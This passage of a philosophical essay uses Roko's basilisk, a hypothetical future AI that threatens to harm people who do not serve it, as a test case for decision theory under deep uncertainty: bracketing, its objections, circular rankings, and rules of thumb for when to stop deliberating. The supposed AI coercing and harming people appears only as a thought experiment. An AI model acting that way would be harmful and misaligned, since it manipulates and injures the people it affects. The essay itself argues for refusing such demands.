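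The basilisk threatens the same person who would bear the burden of complying. If your whole life counts as one beneficiary, you can't tell which act is better for you, and there is no other beneficiary to decide by. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing lives into short episodes. Refusing is then better for the episode in which you would have to comply, and you can set aside a later episode in which either agent might harm you. But suppose one agent would harm you in 2060 and the other in 2070. These episodes conflict in the same way as the two groups of strangers, so the theory gives no answer. It is hard to see why the theory should give an answer when both harms would fall in the same episode but not when they would come ten years apart.

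### Objections to bracketing

The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes a principle behind this kind of reasoning. He argues that if you can't rank two acts by their effects on one person, the reasons concerning that person don't balance exactly, so a small reason concerning someone else needn't decide the matter. Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes a particular view of how reasons combine. They could instead hold that when you can't rank the acts by their effects on a person, those effects give you no reason either way. They accept that they still have to show why their view is attractive, and they rely mainly on the sensible answers it gives in cases like that of the two charities.

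A simpler version of bracketing removes people one at a time, but it can recommend an act that is certain to do less good in total. Suppose you have no idea how likely some event is, and your choice between two acts affects three people.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Act B produces a total of 20 whatever happens, and A produces only 11. But you can't tell which act is better for the second person or for the third. If you remove both, only the first person is left, and A is better for her. B is clearly better for all three people taken together, so the paper prefers the version with the largest sets.

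*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends choosing A. The first person could object to B on her own behalf, while neither of the others has grounds to object to either act. The essay shared second prize in a competition with 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), and two of the judges had developed the theory it criticises. It makes a good case that separate people's complaints matter, but a certain total loss of nine units is a lot to accept for the sake of one. The simpler version also wouldn't help with the basilisk, because the essay treats each person's whole life as a unit.

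Both versions can rank acts in a circle. Suppose you again have no idea how likely some event is, and three acts affect Ann and Ben:

| | Ann | Ben, if the event happens | Ben, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Act B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Act C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

You can't tell whether A or B is better for Ben, so you decide by which is better for Ann and prefer A. For the same reason, you prefer B to C. But C is better for Ben than A by at least 8 whatever happens, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so you prefer C to A. Someone who followed these preferences one at a time might keep paying to exchange one act for the next and end up with the act she started with.

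Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first discarding any plan that would have you make a choice worse at every probability than another available one, then using bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. They aren't confident that this is the best method. It may not recommend gathering information that would change which people you set aside, even when doing so seems obviously right.

### What to do without a ranking

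You can refuse because of the known loss from complying. Maximality and E-admissibility both permit this throughout the original range, and maximality requires it if the loss would exceed 500 units. Bracketing also requires it when both agents would harm the same people. None of these rules requires you to comply in the worked example, though the permissive ones allow it. The case for refusing is weaker if you use gamma-maximin and the threat's probability is the uncertain one, or if your best single estimate of *r* is below 0.9.

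If you refuse now, you can often still comply later, but you usually can't get back money you have handed over. Waiting is therefore worth a little more than refusing for good if you might learn more. However, an agent may count a delay as a refusal, as Pascal thought God would. Waiting also doesn't avoid cluelessness altogether, because the person who decides later may have more money to give but no better judgment.

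Further inquiry makes sense when you can name a question whose answer could move your estimate of *r* across 0.9 and have some way of answering it. For example, you might find an argument that one of the two agents has much less reason to follow through than the other. Imagining more agents is less useful, since you could add them to either side.

The case for stopping is that deliberation itself takes time and effort. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) discuss people whose ordinary decisions could affect the distant future in ways they can't foresee. Such people may be unable to decide at all, or may seem obliged to deliberate far more than is reasonable. Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish whether you chose the right act from whether you decided in a reasonable way, and argue that it is often rational for clueless people to use simple rules of thumb.

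One such rule is to refuse any demand from an agent whose existence you have no evidence for. Suppose someone has thought about the basilisk for a week, and her estimate of *r* has kept moving above and below 0.9 without any new evidence. Another week is unlikely to settle it, so she has good reason to adopt the rule and stop deliberating, even though following it doesn't prove that refusing has the higher expected value. She can reconsider if she learns something about a real agent.
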